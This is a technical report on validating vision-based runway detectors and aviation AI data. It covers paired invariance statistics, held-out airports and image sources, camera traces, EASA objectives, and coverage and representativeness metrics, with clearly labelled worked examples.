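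Developers should also check where each edit took effect. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) marks the area that should change and requires enough change inside it and little outside. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* rejects an image if more than a fifth of its pixels change, or if less than half of the change falls on the intended object. Only 35% to 41% of the edits passed, and people who then checked a sample judged that the editor had removed the right object in 93% of cases. The one-fifth limit would not suit an edit to the fields, which may fill most of the image, but developers can instead require the runway and sky to stay the same.

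These checks should not use a runway detector to decide which edits look wrong. Yin and colleagues excluded areas where a segmentation model's error was unusually high or low, but they chose a loose limit because a successful edit can also cause large errors. In an invariance test, such a filter could remove the failures the test is meant to find.

Generative editing suits some factors better than others. Yin and colleagues produced night scenes that were less realistic than those from an older method, and they suspect that their type of editor handles brightness and light poorly. A simulator is probably the better choice for varying the position of the sun and the shadows.

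### A paired test with 1,000 images

Suppose a developer takes 1,000 images of runways among green fields and makes a second version of each with brown fields. The margin, set beforehand, is a change of one percentage point in the share of runways found. The invented results are as follows:

| | Found among brown fields | Missed among brown fields |
|---|---|---|
| **Found among green fields** | 940 | 24 |
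| **Missed among green fields** | 6 | 30 |

The detector found 964 runways among green fields and 946 among brown ones. It lost 24 and gained 6, for a net loss of 18 in 1,000, or 1.8 percentage points. Only the pairs with different results contribute to this figure. If *b* is the number lost, *c* the number gained and *n* the number of pairs, the standard error of the net loss is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

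The standard error here is √(30 − 0.324) / 1,000, or about 0.54 percentage points. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.7 to 2.9 points. The detector fails the test because part of this interval is above the one-point margin. The true loss could still be acceptable, since the lower end is below one point, but the developer has not demonstrated invariance.

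If the detector had instead lost three runways and gained three, the net change would be zero, with an interval of about plus or minus 0.5 points. This is inside the margin, so the detector would pass. The formula is only approximate with so few changes, but a method suited to small counts gives about plus or minus 0.6 points, which is also inside the margin.

Pairing makes the test more precise because differences between the runways largely cancel out. If the developer had instead used 1,000 images with green fields and 1,000 unrelated images with brown fields, those differences would add to the uncertainty, and the same two totals would give an interval from about 0 to 3.6 points.

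A net change can also hide a strong response to the factor. In a test of 10,000 pairs with 600 losses and 600 gains, the net change is zero and the interval is about plus or minus 0.7 points. The detector would pass, even though the colour of the fields changed the result for 12% of the pairs. It is therefore sensible to set a separate margin for the share of runways lost, however many are gained.

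### Why "no significant difference" is not invariance

A common significance test checks whether the data rule out a change of exactly zero. A test with too few pairs may fail to rule it out even when the factor has an effect, though people often take this result to mean that there is none. Suppose the developer uses 100 pairs, and the detector loses two runways and gains one. The net loss is one point, with an interval from about −2.4 to 4.4. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of more than four points.

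This way of testing also rewards a developer for collecting less data, since a smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference. If the confidence interval must instead fall within a set margin, a small test fails because its interval is too wide.

Very large tests can lead to the opposite mistake. If the detector loses 400 runways and gains 200 in 100,000 pairs, the net loss is 0.2 percentage points, with an interval of about 0.15 to 0.25. The difference is highly significant but well inside a margin of one percentage point.

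### Images from the same airport

The intervals above assume that the 1,000 pairs are independent. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) estimates TaxiNet's error probabilities from 11,108 images and states a similar assumption, that the images are independent samples from a distribution that does not change. Runway images are rarely independent, because brown fields that hide the runway in one image of an airport may well hide it in others.

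A standard correction shows how much this can matter. If each airport contributes *m* pairs, and the results of two pairs from the same airport have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 20 airports, 50 pairs from each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9. The 1,000 pairs provide about as much information as 170 independent ones, and every interval becomes about 2.4 times as wide. The detector that lost three runways and gained three now has an interval of about ±1.2 points, so it no longer passes.

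The developer can also estimate the interval without assuming a value for the correlation. They draw 20 airports at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and calculate the net loss over all the pairs from those airports. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* uses this approach for edits that share a source photograph. With only 20 airports, the estimate is still rough, and more images of the same airports will not improve it much.

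The developer should also publish the losses for each airport, because the total doesn't show how they are distributed. If the 24 lost runways are spread over all 20 airports, the detector loses one or two of the 50 runway images at each. If they are all at one airport, it loses almost half of the images there and none elsewhere.

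## Testing on new airports, image sources and cameras

In an intervention test, developers have to choose which factor to change. To test for factors that nobody has identified, they can change many at once. At a new airport, for example, the land, pavement, paint and buildings all differ from those in the training images, as do any other airport features that the ODD leaves out. If the detector works as well there as before, this combination of changes did no harm. If it does worse, at least one of the changes may have mattered, and the developers have a reason to look for it. A new image source or camera changes a different set of factors.

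### A detector trained only on Lisbon

Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues (2021), in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, tried an extreme version of this test. They took the positions of airliners landing at Lisbon in January 2021 from ADS-B, the signal that aircraft use to broadcast their position, and rendered 8,000 views in the X-Plane simulator. Only the position varied between views, because the time was always 2 pm on a cloudless day and the aircraft always flew level and pointed along the runway.

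They trained one detector on the recorded positions and another on positions shifted at random within a 40-metre box. They then tested both on images that differed from the training images in one further respect at a time:

- the time of day, from 6:30 am to 7 pm
- the roll, up to 7° either way
- the pitch, up to 10° above the horizon
- the yaw, up to 20° either way
- the amount of cloud, in six steps
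- the airport, either Paris-Orly or Hamad International in Doha

Average precision fell sharply at Orly and to a fraction of the Lisbon score at Doha. The other changes lowered it far less. Attitude mattered mainly at close range, while cloud and time of day mattered mainly at long range. Lindén and colleagues concluded that the airport is the most important thing to vary in the training data.

This ranking depends partly on the size of each change. A roll of 7° is small compared with the 30° that LARD 2.0 permits at long range, while a new airport replaces almost everything in the picture. Training on one airport also doesn't require a network to learn what runways have in common. The streets around Lisbon's runway never moved relative to it, so they indicated its position as well as the pavement did.

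The result therefore shows that some differences between airports affect a detector but are not captured by time, cloud and attitude. It doesn't show which differences matter, or how much performance a detector trained on many airports would lose. Lindén and colleagues thought that Lisbon looked more like Orly than like Doha, which fits the scores, but two airports are too few to establish a pattern.

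In the other tests by Lindén and colleagues, the new data still resembled the training data. One test set had 24,000 images based on flights in March and April, but the runway, time of day and weather were the same as in training, so it tested only new aircraft positions. They also used ten real videos of landings at Stockholm Skavsta, training on seven and testing on one at a time. Detectors trained only on real images reached an average precision of 78.5 out of 100, but the runway in every test video also appeared in the training data. They acknowledge that testing on a runway missing from the training data would be more realistic.

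### Held-out airports in LARD 2.0

The LARD 2.0 detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained on runways inside the ODD scored 0.967 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on 53,610 runways at about 130 held-out airports, so a collapse like the one at Doha is avoidable. To measure how much the new airports lowered the score, one would also need the detector's score on new images of airports it was trained on.

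The score applies to airports like those in the dataset, which are busy and have good satellite imagery. According to the project page, deel-ai's *LARD dataset*, the team split the airports randomly between training and testing. Real-world correlations, such as the one between runways and parallel taxiways, therefore appear in both sets.

Rare kinds of airport may also be missing from the test. If 2% of airports have some unusual feature, a random sample of 130 has about a 7% chance of including none of them. For a sample of 20, the chance is 67%.

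Developers who suspect that a detector will do badly on one kind of airport, but don't know which factor is responsible, can hold out every airport of that kind. For example, they might train without desert airports and then test on them. This is a harder test than a random split because no similar airport remains in the training data. It also better matches what happens when an airline starts flying to a region that the developers did not sample.

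### Held-out image sources

Bougacha and colleagues then trained eleven more detectors with the same design and settings, varying only the sources of the training images. They trained five detectors on a single source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five. They tested each detector on every source, always at held-out airports.

| Training images | Performance at held-out airports |
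|---|---|
| X-Plane only | Good on X-Plane images, poor on all other sources |
| ArcGIS only, or Bing Maps only | Reasonably good on each other's images, less good on 3D renderings |
| Google Earth Studio only | Better than the other single-source detectors on most other sources |
| Four of the five sources | Between the single-source detectors and the one with all five, and closer to the latter |
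| All five sources | Best on average |

The sources render the same scenarios, so different airports or flight paths cannot explain most of the gaps between them. The match is imperfect because the team discarded more images from some sources than from others, but the comparison is close to an intervention test of image source. Changing the source changes textures, lighting, buildings and sharpness together.

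Bougacha and colleagues suggest that the X-Plane detector overfitted to the simulator's 3D runway models and their textures. ArcGIS and Bing Maps both lay flat satellite photographs over the terrain, which would explain why detectors transfer well between them. Google Earth Studio adds 3D buildings to satellite imagery, so it has something in common with both X-Plane and the other two sources.

A shortage of images is unlikely to explain the X-Plane result. X-Plane supplied 25,550 images to the whole dataset, more than any source except Flight Simulator, while Bing Maps supplied only 18,125. X-Plane's runway textures could plausibly explain the result, but its lighting and vegetation also differ from those in the other sources. Developers could test the texture explanation by replacing only the runway textures in X-Plane and training again.

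Detectors therefore worked well at new airports but often badly on new image sources. The variety of airports and sources in the training data seems to explain this difference, so it doesn't show that airports matter less. The detector that scored 0.967 was trained on about 130 airports, so a new one was likely to resemble some of them. The X-Plane detector was trained on only one source, and detectors trained on four sources did much better on the fifth. Lindén and colleagues' detectors were trained on only one airport, and they failed at new airports too.

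The tests that trained on four sources may still be too easy. When the team left out ArcGIS, the very similar Bing Maps remained in the training data. Images from an aircraft's camera may not resemble any of the five sources that closely. Bougacha and colleagues applied a detector trained on all five to a cockpit video of a sunny landing at Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset, but they presented this as a demonstration, without a score.

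### From simulated to real images

Chigot and colleagues measured this last step on real images from aircraft cameras. Their test set had 200 daytime and 200 night images from eight American airports, none of which appeared in any training set. For training, they had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports and 10,000 synthetic X-Plane images from 199 airports. In a second round, half of the synthetic images showed night scenes.

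The scores below are average precision over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, on a scale of 0 to 100. "Aligned" means an extra term in training pushed the network to represent real and synthetic runways in the same way.

| Training images | Day, no synthetic night images | Day, with synthetic night images | Night, with synthetic night images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only | 59.0 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
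| Real and synthetic | 65.3 | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Real and synthetic, aligned | 63.7 | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The detector trained only on real images appears in both rounds because its training data did not change.

By day, training on X-Plane alone worked as well as training on real images. This seems to conflict with the poor transfer from X-Plane in LARD 2.0, but the synthetic set here had ten times as many images as the real set and over ten times as many airports. Its variety may have made up for its unrealistic appearance, or the detector trained on real images may have been weak because it saw only 19 airports. A fairer comparison would use the same 19 airports and the same number of images for both.

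Small differences in the table mean little. The test set has 25 images per airport, and if results for images of the same airport have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 images provide about as much information as 59 independent ones. The gaps between the two ways of combining real and synthetic images could easily be due to chance.

The effect of night is much larger. The detector trained on real daytime images lost 43 of its 59 points at the same eight airports, a bigger change than any difference between training methods. Detectors trained on synthetic night images did far better. However, Chigot and colleagues scored only the second round at night, so the table does not separate the benefit of night images from that of 180 extra airports. Testing the first-round detectors at night would separate the two.

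The score of 58.6 at new airports is also not directly comparable with the 78.5 that Lindén and colleagues reported for a familiar one, although both groups trained the same type of detector on real images. Lindén and colleagues marked the runways by hand, whereas Chigot and colleagues calculated their positions from GPS data and warn that poor calibration and cloud may have caused errors. Worse labels can lower a score even if the detector is equally good.

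### Traces of the camera

Pictures from two good cameras can look the same to a person. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) investigated whether neural networks can still tell the cameras apart. They studied 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. Many object detectors contain an encoder, including the type of detector that Lindén and Chigot used.

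Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs with records of the camera and its settings. They masked the central 95% of each image, which left the encoders almost unable to recognise what it showed. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from each encoder's output. No photographer had pictures in both the training and test sets. There were nine manufacturers, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifier's accuracy exceeded 20% with every encoder trained to match images to captions, and 30% with some of them.

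CLIP is a widely used encoder trained on captions. With the images uncovered, 70% of the ten photographs it represented as most similar to a given photograph came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone). The figure was 53% for an encoder trained on labelled photographs.

An encoder may contain information about the camera that does not affect what it recognises. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tested this by deliberately creating a shortcut. They compressed the photographs in a standard classification dataset with 22 JPEG settings and linked each class to one setting, weakly in some versions of the dataset and perfectly in others.

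The more strongly compression was linked to the classes in the training data, the more the networks relied on it. Strong links reduced their accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images with the same link, so a test set from the usual source would have favoured networks that used the shortcut. The networks also became better at identifying the camera's manufacturer, although only compression had been linked to the classes. They had apparently learned to use faint pixel-level traces in general.

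Camera settings had a similar effect. In a large collection of captioned web images, Stojnić and colleagues found that pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They selected three sets of 6.4 million images with weaker, natural and stronger links between subject and camera settings, and trained networks on each. They then tested whether the networks could match photographs of the same scene across cameras, using 730 pairs that Ramos and colleagues had taken with a smartphone and an older digital camera. The type of camera used for the non-matching photographs disrupted matching more in networks trained on stronger links.

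None of these networks was a runway detector. A camera trace is less useful for finding runways because it is spread over the whole image, so it cannot show where the runway is on its own. It becomes useful if different cameras tend to record the runway in different places. In the real videos in the first LARD dataset, runways are often towards the bottom right. A network trained on a mixture of these and generated images could learn to predict a runway there whenever it detected the trace of a cockpit camera. If the training set also included images without runways, and most of them came from one camera, the trace could help the network predict whether an image contained a runway.

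Building on the paired photographs, developers could test this by mounting two camera models side by side on one aircraft and comparing the detector's output on frames taken at the same moment. The airport, light and weather would be identical, and they could correct for the small distance between the lenses and any difference in field of view. Any remaining difference in output would come from the cameras and their image processing.

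### Generative models as stand-ins for unnamed factors

Flying to more airports is expensive, so developers may want to generate images that vary in ways they cannot name. They can train a generative model, a network that produces images like those in its training set, on runway images labelled with the declared parameters. Its inputs are those parameters and a few random numbers, called latent variables. Since the declared parameters do not determine the whole image, the model has to use the latent variables to represent the rest, such as the colour of the land and the direction of the light.

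In the notation used earlier, the latent variables replace *u*. The developers keep *p* fixed, vary the latent variables and record where the detector fails. With five latent variables and ten values for each, they can test all 100,000 combinations for a given *p*, whereas testing every combination of values for a million pixels would be impossible.

The search covers only the variation the model has learned. If its training images include no snow, the model can't be expected to produce snow at any setting of the latent variables. It may also leave out rare features or blur fine ones, which is a serious problem when the runway is seven pixels wide. The latent variables also have no names, and one might change both the season and the haze. A failure therefore gives the developers an image to inspect, but not a parameter they can add to the ODD.

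Generated images may also inherit camera traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all compressed in the same way. The networks became about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on photographs, although the researchers had expected the generated images to be free of traces. They suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training data. If so, images from a generator trained on one camera's photographs would be a poor substitute for images from a different camera.

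### Other reasons for a lower score

A lower score on new images could be due to a shortcut, but it could also have several other causes, some of which leave a recognisable pattern.

The runways may look smaller. Lindén and colleagues point out that an error of one pixel reduces the IoU more for a small box than for a large one. At 6,000 metres, moving the box one pixel sideways gives an IoU of about 0.74 for a runway 45 metres wide, but about 0.63 for one 30 metres wide. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector would pass on the wider runway and fail on the narrower one with the same pixel error. Comparing only runways of similar width in pixels removes most of this effect.

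The labels may be in the wrong place. Suppose the recorded corners of a 45-metre runway are all 3 metres too far to the left. A perfect box will then have an IoU with the label of about

(45 − 3) / (45 + 3) = 0.875.

This figure is the same at every distance, because the runway and the offset shrink in proportion. It applies to an aircraft that is lined up with the runway and has its wings level. Label errors of this kind therefore lower the score at strict thresholds throughout the approach, while errors of a fixed number of pixels lower it most at long range. If a score falls at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.5, the developers should check a sample of labels by hand before they look for a shortcut.

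Scoring rules can also lower a detector's score. Bougacha and colleagues trained another detector to find runways both inside and slightly outside the ODD. It scored 0.870 at a threshold of 0.5 when only runways inside the ODD counted as correct, because its boxes around the other runways counted as false detections. The same detector scored 0.967 when the team counted those runways as correct too.

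A detector may also score poorly on new airports because it had too little training data. To check this, developers can train it on a quarter, a half and all of the available images and plot its scores on the new airports. If the scores are still rising, more data may help, although the detector may still be relying on a shortcut. Developers should test the effects of adding images and adding airports in separate experiments.

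Finally, the new images may be harder for any detector, for example because they are blurred. The best check is to train a second detector on images of the new kind and test it on others. If it does well, the images contain enough information, and the first detector must not have learned to use it. The LARD 2.0 experiments include this control by testing a detector trained on all five sources alongside the single-source ones.

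### Checking for missing parameters with the spread between airports

With enough held-out airports, developers can look for signs of missing parameters without knowing what those parameters are. They compare how much the detection rate varies between airports with how much it would vary by chance. The detection rate is the share of runways found at fixed confidence and IoU thresholds. It is easier to use here than average precision because its chance variation has a simple formula.

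Suppose a test set has 200 images of each of 20 airports, with one runway per image, and the detector finds 95% of the runways. If every airport were equally difficult and the images were independent, the standard deviation between airports would be

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 percentage points. Around 19 of the 20 airports would have a rate between 92% and 98%.

Now suppose the observed standard deviation is 6 points. Variances add, so the part that chance does not explain is

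√(6² − 1.5²) ≈ 5.8 points.

Twenty airports give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the 6-point spread runs from about 4.6 to 8.8 points. Even the lower end is three times the spread expected from chance alone.

Very different sets of results can have the same spread, so here too the developers should list the result for each airport. For example, if 18 airports have a rate of 97% and two have a rate of 77%, the average is 95% and the standard deviation is about 6 points.

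The declared parameters may explain some of the variation, so the next step is to adjust for them:

1. Estimate how the detection rate depends on each declared parameter, such as distance.
2. Use this to calculate the rate that each airport should have, given the positions and attitudes in its images.
3. Subtract the expected rate from the observed one. The difference is the airport's residual.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the residuals and remove the part due to chance.

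For example, the detector might find 99% of runways within 2,500 metres and 91% of those further away. If 80% of the images of one airport are taken from beyond 2,500 metres, its expected rate is 0.2 × 99 + 0.8 × 91 = 92.6%. If its observed rate is 77%, the residual is −15.6 points. This airport is 18 points below the average, and distance explains only 2.4 of those points.

Suppose the residuals of all 20 airports have a standard deviation of 5 points. After removing the variation due to chance, a standard deviation of about 4.8 points remains, which accounts for two-thirds of the real variance between airports. In that case, something the ODD does not declare is making some airports harder than others, unless the labels or the scoring are wrong.

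The adjustment in the first step can go wrong. If the desert airports in the test have the steepest approaches, a simple regression may attribute the effect of the desert to the descent angle, and the residuals will show no sign of the error. Comparing images of the same airport is a safer way to estimate each parameter's effect, because the landscape stays the same.

When the test images come from real flights, developers need several landings per airport, on different days, so that they can estimate the variation between landings separately from the differences between airports. If the 200 images of an airport come from only four landings, haze during one landing can affect 50 of them, and its effect will look like a property of the airport.

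Developers can use large residuals to decide where to look. They can compare images of the worst and best airports, list the visible differences and test each one with an intervention, since some differences will be coincidences.

Small residuals are weaker evidence, because the check cannot detect a factor that is the same at all 20 airports, such as the camera, or absent from all of them, such as snow. It may also miss factors that vary as much within each airport as between airports, such as the height of the sun, because their effects average out.

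Outsiders could run this check on LARD 2.0, because its images, labels and trained detectors are public. The test set has roughly 80 labelled runway views inside the ODD per airport from each image source, so at a detection rate of 95%, chance alone would produce a spread of about 2.4 points. Comparing the five sources also helps to interpret the residuals, because poor detection at an airport in only one source is probably due to that source's imagery or labels, while poor detection in all five is more likely due to the airport itself.

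## Correcting a coverage claim for undeclared factors

A coverage claim is the claim that the test data cover the ODD. Developers use it as evidence that the detector will perform throughout the ODD. If the ODD leaves out a factor that affects detection, the coverage figure can be correct while the conclusion about performance is wrong. The size of the error is easy to calculate once someone has identified the factor.

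### EASA's objectives for data and the ODD

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper (2024) lists objectives for developers and "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways a developer might meet them. EASA presents the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Seven of the objectives matter most for a coverage claim.

| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | State requirements for the data, including their accuracy, origin, completeness and representativeness |
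| DA-07 | Have experts review whether the ODD's parameters and ranges are correct and complete |
| DM-07 | Check the data against the requirements |
| DM-08 | Reassess the ODD, and confirm that the test data cover all of it |
| LM-04 | Give a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data |
| LM-13 | Test the model in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog |
| LM-16 | Evaluate performance for all pairs of ODD parameters |

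Only DA-07 and DM-08 call for checking whether the list of parameters is right. DA-07 relies on expert review, which is likely to miss whatever the experts consider irrelevant. The other objectives mostly assume the list is right. For example, EASA suggests assessing completeness by dividing the ODD into cells and counting the data points in each.

Pairwise coverage under LM-16 is much easier to achieve than coverage of every combination. If a developer divides each of the six geometric parameters in the LARD ODD into five bins, full coverage requires 15,625 combinations of bins, while pairwise coverage requires only 375 pairs. Neither count includes shadows or land colour, because they are not among the six parameters.

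EASA warns that checking only parameters and simple image features such as brightness might be too shallow, because "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images". It therefore also suggests methods that work on the images themselves. One is to project the data onto two or three dimensions and look for empty areas in the plot. Another is to build a program that estimates whether a dataset comes from the expected distribution. Both can reveal undeclared differences between datasets, but they need images to compare. If nobody has collected images of snow-covered runways, the plot might not show a gap where they are missing.

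The concept paper also lists errors that can arise from using different cameras in development and operation, or from collecting data from a single source. It says the test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate. A runway detector tested only on images from virtual globes would not meet this ideal.

### Generalisation bounds

The limit that LM-04 asks for is called a generalisation bound. One version in the concept paper is

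gap < √((*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*).

Here *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension *d* measures how complex a pattern this type of model can fit. If *d* is one million, the developer needs about 3.5 billion images to limit the gap to five percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the training set is unreasonably large, and suggests using a large test set instead.

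Even a tight bound would not solve the problem of undeclared factors. The concept paper's glossary defines generalisation as performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, and an airport with more shadows or different soil has a different distribution.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find practical ways to meet these objectives. Its final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), identifies more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. The consortium tested methods on collision avoidance data, images of aircraft damage and recordings of air traffic controllers, but not on runway images.

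None of the methods could isolate the effect of even a few of these factors, and the consortium concluded that no single method was enough. Most were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness, so experts had to interpret the results. The consortium still found the methods useful for organising an assessment. It also obtained precise generalisation bounds for moderately sized networks, but the bounds for deep networks were inconclusive.

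The MLEAP Consortium recommends basing the assessment on both the ODD and the trained model. Developers use the ODD to decide what data to collect, then use the model's errors to find where the data need to change. This is a good reason to report coverage with results from intervention tests and tests at held-out airports, since an image count contains no information about the model.

### Status of the rules in late 2026

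EASA has begun to turn this guidance into regulation. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA published it in November 2025, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. It was planned for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

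EASA also released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and opened a ten-week consultation on it. The new issue adds other kinds of AI, such as reinforcement learning, and more autonomous systems. Its objectives may differ from those of Issue 02, so a coverage claim should name the issue it follows.

The industry standard ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983, should eventually provide more detail, and EASA expects to draw on it for its means of compliance. The target date for publication was June 2026. Several papers on runway data quote earlier drafts, so a developer who cites the standard should check the current version and give its date.

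### Computing completeness

EASA does not specify exactly how to calculate coverage. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* proposes the following procedure:

1. Group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain, if this does not hide a difference that affects safety.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, and whether each dependency follows from physics or is only statistical.
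3. Remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety.
4. Divide each range into bins, with narrower bins where the parameter matters more.
5. Count the cells that contain at least one data point, and divide by the total number of cells. Coverage is sufficient only at 100%.
6. Create new test scenarios for the empty cells and repeat the count.

The paper applies this to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that uses neural networks to tell pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its ODD has five variables: the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until they are closest (60 bins), and the system's previous advice (9 bins). This gives 55,296,000 cells.

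The largest reduction comes from giving two of the variables a single bin each. The other aircraft always flew level in the simulations, so its vertical speed needed only one bin. The paper also combined all nine values of the previous advice into one bin, because its aim was to cover the positions and movements of the aircraft.

It then applied two constraints. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come within 100 feet of each other in time. One aircraft flies level and the other can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With *τ* seconds left, the largest relevant difference in altitude is therefore about

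100 + 53*τ* feet,

up to the ODD's limit of 1,500 feet. With 10 seconds left, any difference above about 630 feet is excluded. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

| Stage | Cells | Cells with data |
|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | Not reported |
| Two variables reduced to one bin each | 192,000 | 6,455 (3.36%) |
| After both constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 (2.62%) |

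The data came from earlier simulations that were not designed for coverage, and its 1.97 million rows filled few of the cells. Coverage fell after the constraints were applied because they removed 69% of the filled cells. The method still listed the missing cells, which developers can use to plan further simulations.

Combining the values of the previous advice in effect makes that variable an undeclared factor, because a cell now counts as covered whatever the previous advice was. The variable can affect the output, since the system uses it to avoid switching back and forth between instructions. The second constraint also deserves scrutiny, because a mistaken instruction could turn two aircraft that are moving apart back towards each other.

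The paper states that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for safety, because a data point in a cell shows only that someone tested the system there. Even a correct result is weak evidence, since one success in one attempt is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 95%.

### Computing representativeness

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for checking whether the data have the right distribution, and applies it to VerticalCAS (called VCAS in the paper) and HCAS, a similar system that gives turning advice.

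The developer first chooses a target distribution for each parameter. Real operational data are the preferred source, followed by representative simulations, physical assumptions, and finally expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, the developer marks the parameter as undefined. The developer then divides the parameter into bins and compares the target share *P* of each bin with the observed share *Q*, using two measures:

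- The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the sum of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) over all bins. It is 0 for a perfect match, and Stefani and colleagues treat 0.5 or more as a failure.
- *Cramér's V* is the square root of the sum of (*Q* − *P*)²/*P* over all bins. It is also 0 for a perfect match, and 0.4 or more is a failure.

They rejected the more familiar chi-squared test because it flags even negligible differences in a dataset with 1.97 million rows. Their thresholds are suggestions, not regulatory limits.

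A parameter passes only if every bin contains data and both measures are within tolerance. These are four of the eight results:

| Parameter | Bins with data | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until closest (VCAS) | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.0013, excellent |
| Difference in altitude (VCAS) | 89.65% | 1.0382, fail | 0.1682, good |
| Own vertical speed (VCAS) | 64.35% | 1.5507, fail | 0.2357, moderate |
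| Relative heading (HCAS) | 95.29% | 1.1599, fail | 0.5563, fail |

The altitude data fill most of the bins but cluster near zero, while the target is a broad normal distribution. Stefani and colleagues chose that target from expert judgement and acknowledge that it may be too broad, since real encounters mostly involve small differences. A failure can therefore mean that the target is wrong.

The values of Cramér's V also seem too low. If V were 0.1682 as defined above, the KL divergence could not exceed about 0.4, even with the small probability that the method assigns to empty bins, but the reported divergence is 1.0382. Stefani and colleagues describe V as also adjusted for the degrees of freedom, which would make it about ten times smaller with 100 bins. Without that adjustment, V for altitude would be about 1.7, a clear failure. Anyone who applies these thresholds should first check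 which version of the formula the software uses.

### Why these methods suit collision avoidance better than images

In both papers, the ODD consists of the variables that the collision avoidance system receives as input. Stefani and colleagues note that an ODD would normally also include conditions such as scenery, which they leave out. Two data points in the same cell are therefore nearly the same input, apart from the previous advice. In the completeness study, a cell spans 30 feet of altitude difference, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second. If the results still vary too much within a cell, the developers can make the cells smaller.

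Smaller cells do not help a runway detector in the same way, because two images can match in distance to the nearest metre and roll to the nearest degree while one shows snow and the other desert.

The completeness paper describes a related limit. Its count covers the input parameters but not the network's internal representation, where similar inputs may end up far apart. The method also requires parameters with a natural order, such as distance or brightness. Pavement material has none, so adding "asphalt or concrete" to the ODD would have to be handled separately.

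### How the failure rate depends on the mixture

In the notation used earlier, *e(p, u)* is the failure rate for declared parameters *p* and undeclared factors *u*. Let *w(u | p)* be the share of images in cell *p* that have the undeclared factors *u*. The failure rate that a test measures in that cell is, apart from chance,

*E(p)* = Σ *w(u | p)* *e(p, u)*,

where the sum runs over all values of *u*. This is an average of the failure rates, weighted by how often each value of *u* occurs.

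The weights come from the test set and may be different at another airport, in which case *E(p)* changes even if the detector and the declared parameters stay the same. Completeness depends only on whether each cell contains images, and representativeness, as ED-324 defines it, depends only on how the images are distributed over *p*. Neither includes *w*, so both can be perfect before and after the change.

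For a factor that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

*E* = *e*₀ + *w*(*e*₁ − *e*₀),

where *e*₀ is the failure rate without the factor, *e*₁ is the rate with it, and *w* is the share of images that have it. A factor therefore causes a large error in the claim only if it has a strong effect on the detector and its frequency also changes a lot. A list that is complete in the sense of keeping the error rate within a tolerance limits the first of these, so the frequency no longer matters much.

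### An example with 60 cells

Suppose an ODD has three parameters: distance in five bins, descent angle in four and roll in three, which gives 60 cells. The developers collect 50 test images for each cell, or 3,000 in total, so coverage is 100%. The specified distribution is even over the cells, so the data are also representative.

In 2% of the images, a building casts a shadow across the runway. The detector misses 30% of the runways with such a shadow and 1% of the others. The test therefore has a miss rate of

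0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.58%.

This is about 47 missed runways, of which 18 are among the 60 images with shadows. At a new airport with tall hangars beside the runway, the shadow is present in 40% of approaches. The expected miss rate there is

0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 1% = 12.6%.

| Share of approaches with the shadow | Miss rate | Coverage of the declared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 100% |
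| 2% (test set) | 1.58% | 100% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 100% |
| 40% (new airport) | 12.6% | 100% |

The miss rate at the new airport is eight times the test result, although every approach is inside the ODD. If the landing system can tolerate a miss rate of 2%, the detector is acceptable only at airports where the shadow occurs in less than about 3.4% of approaches.

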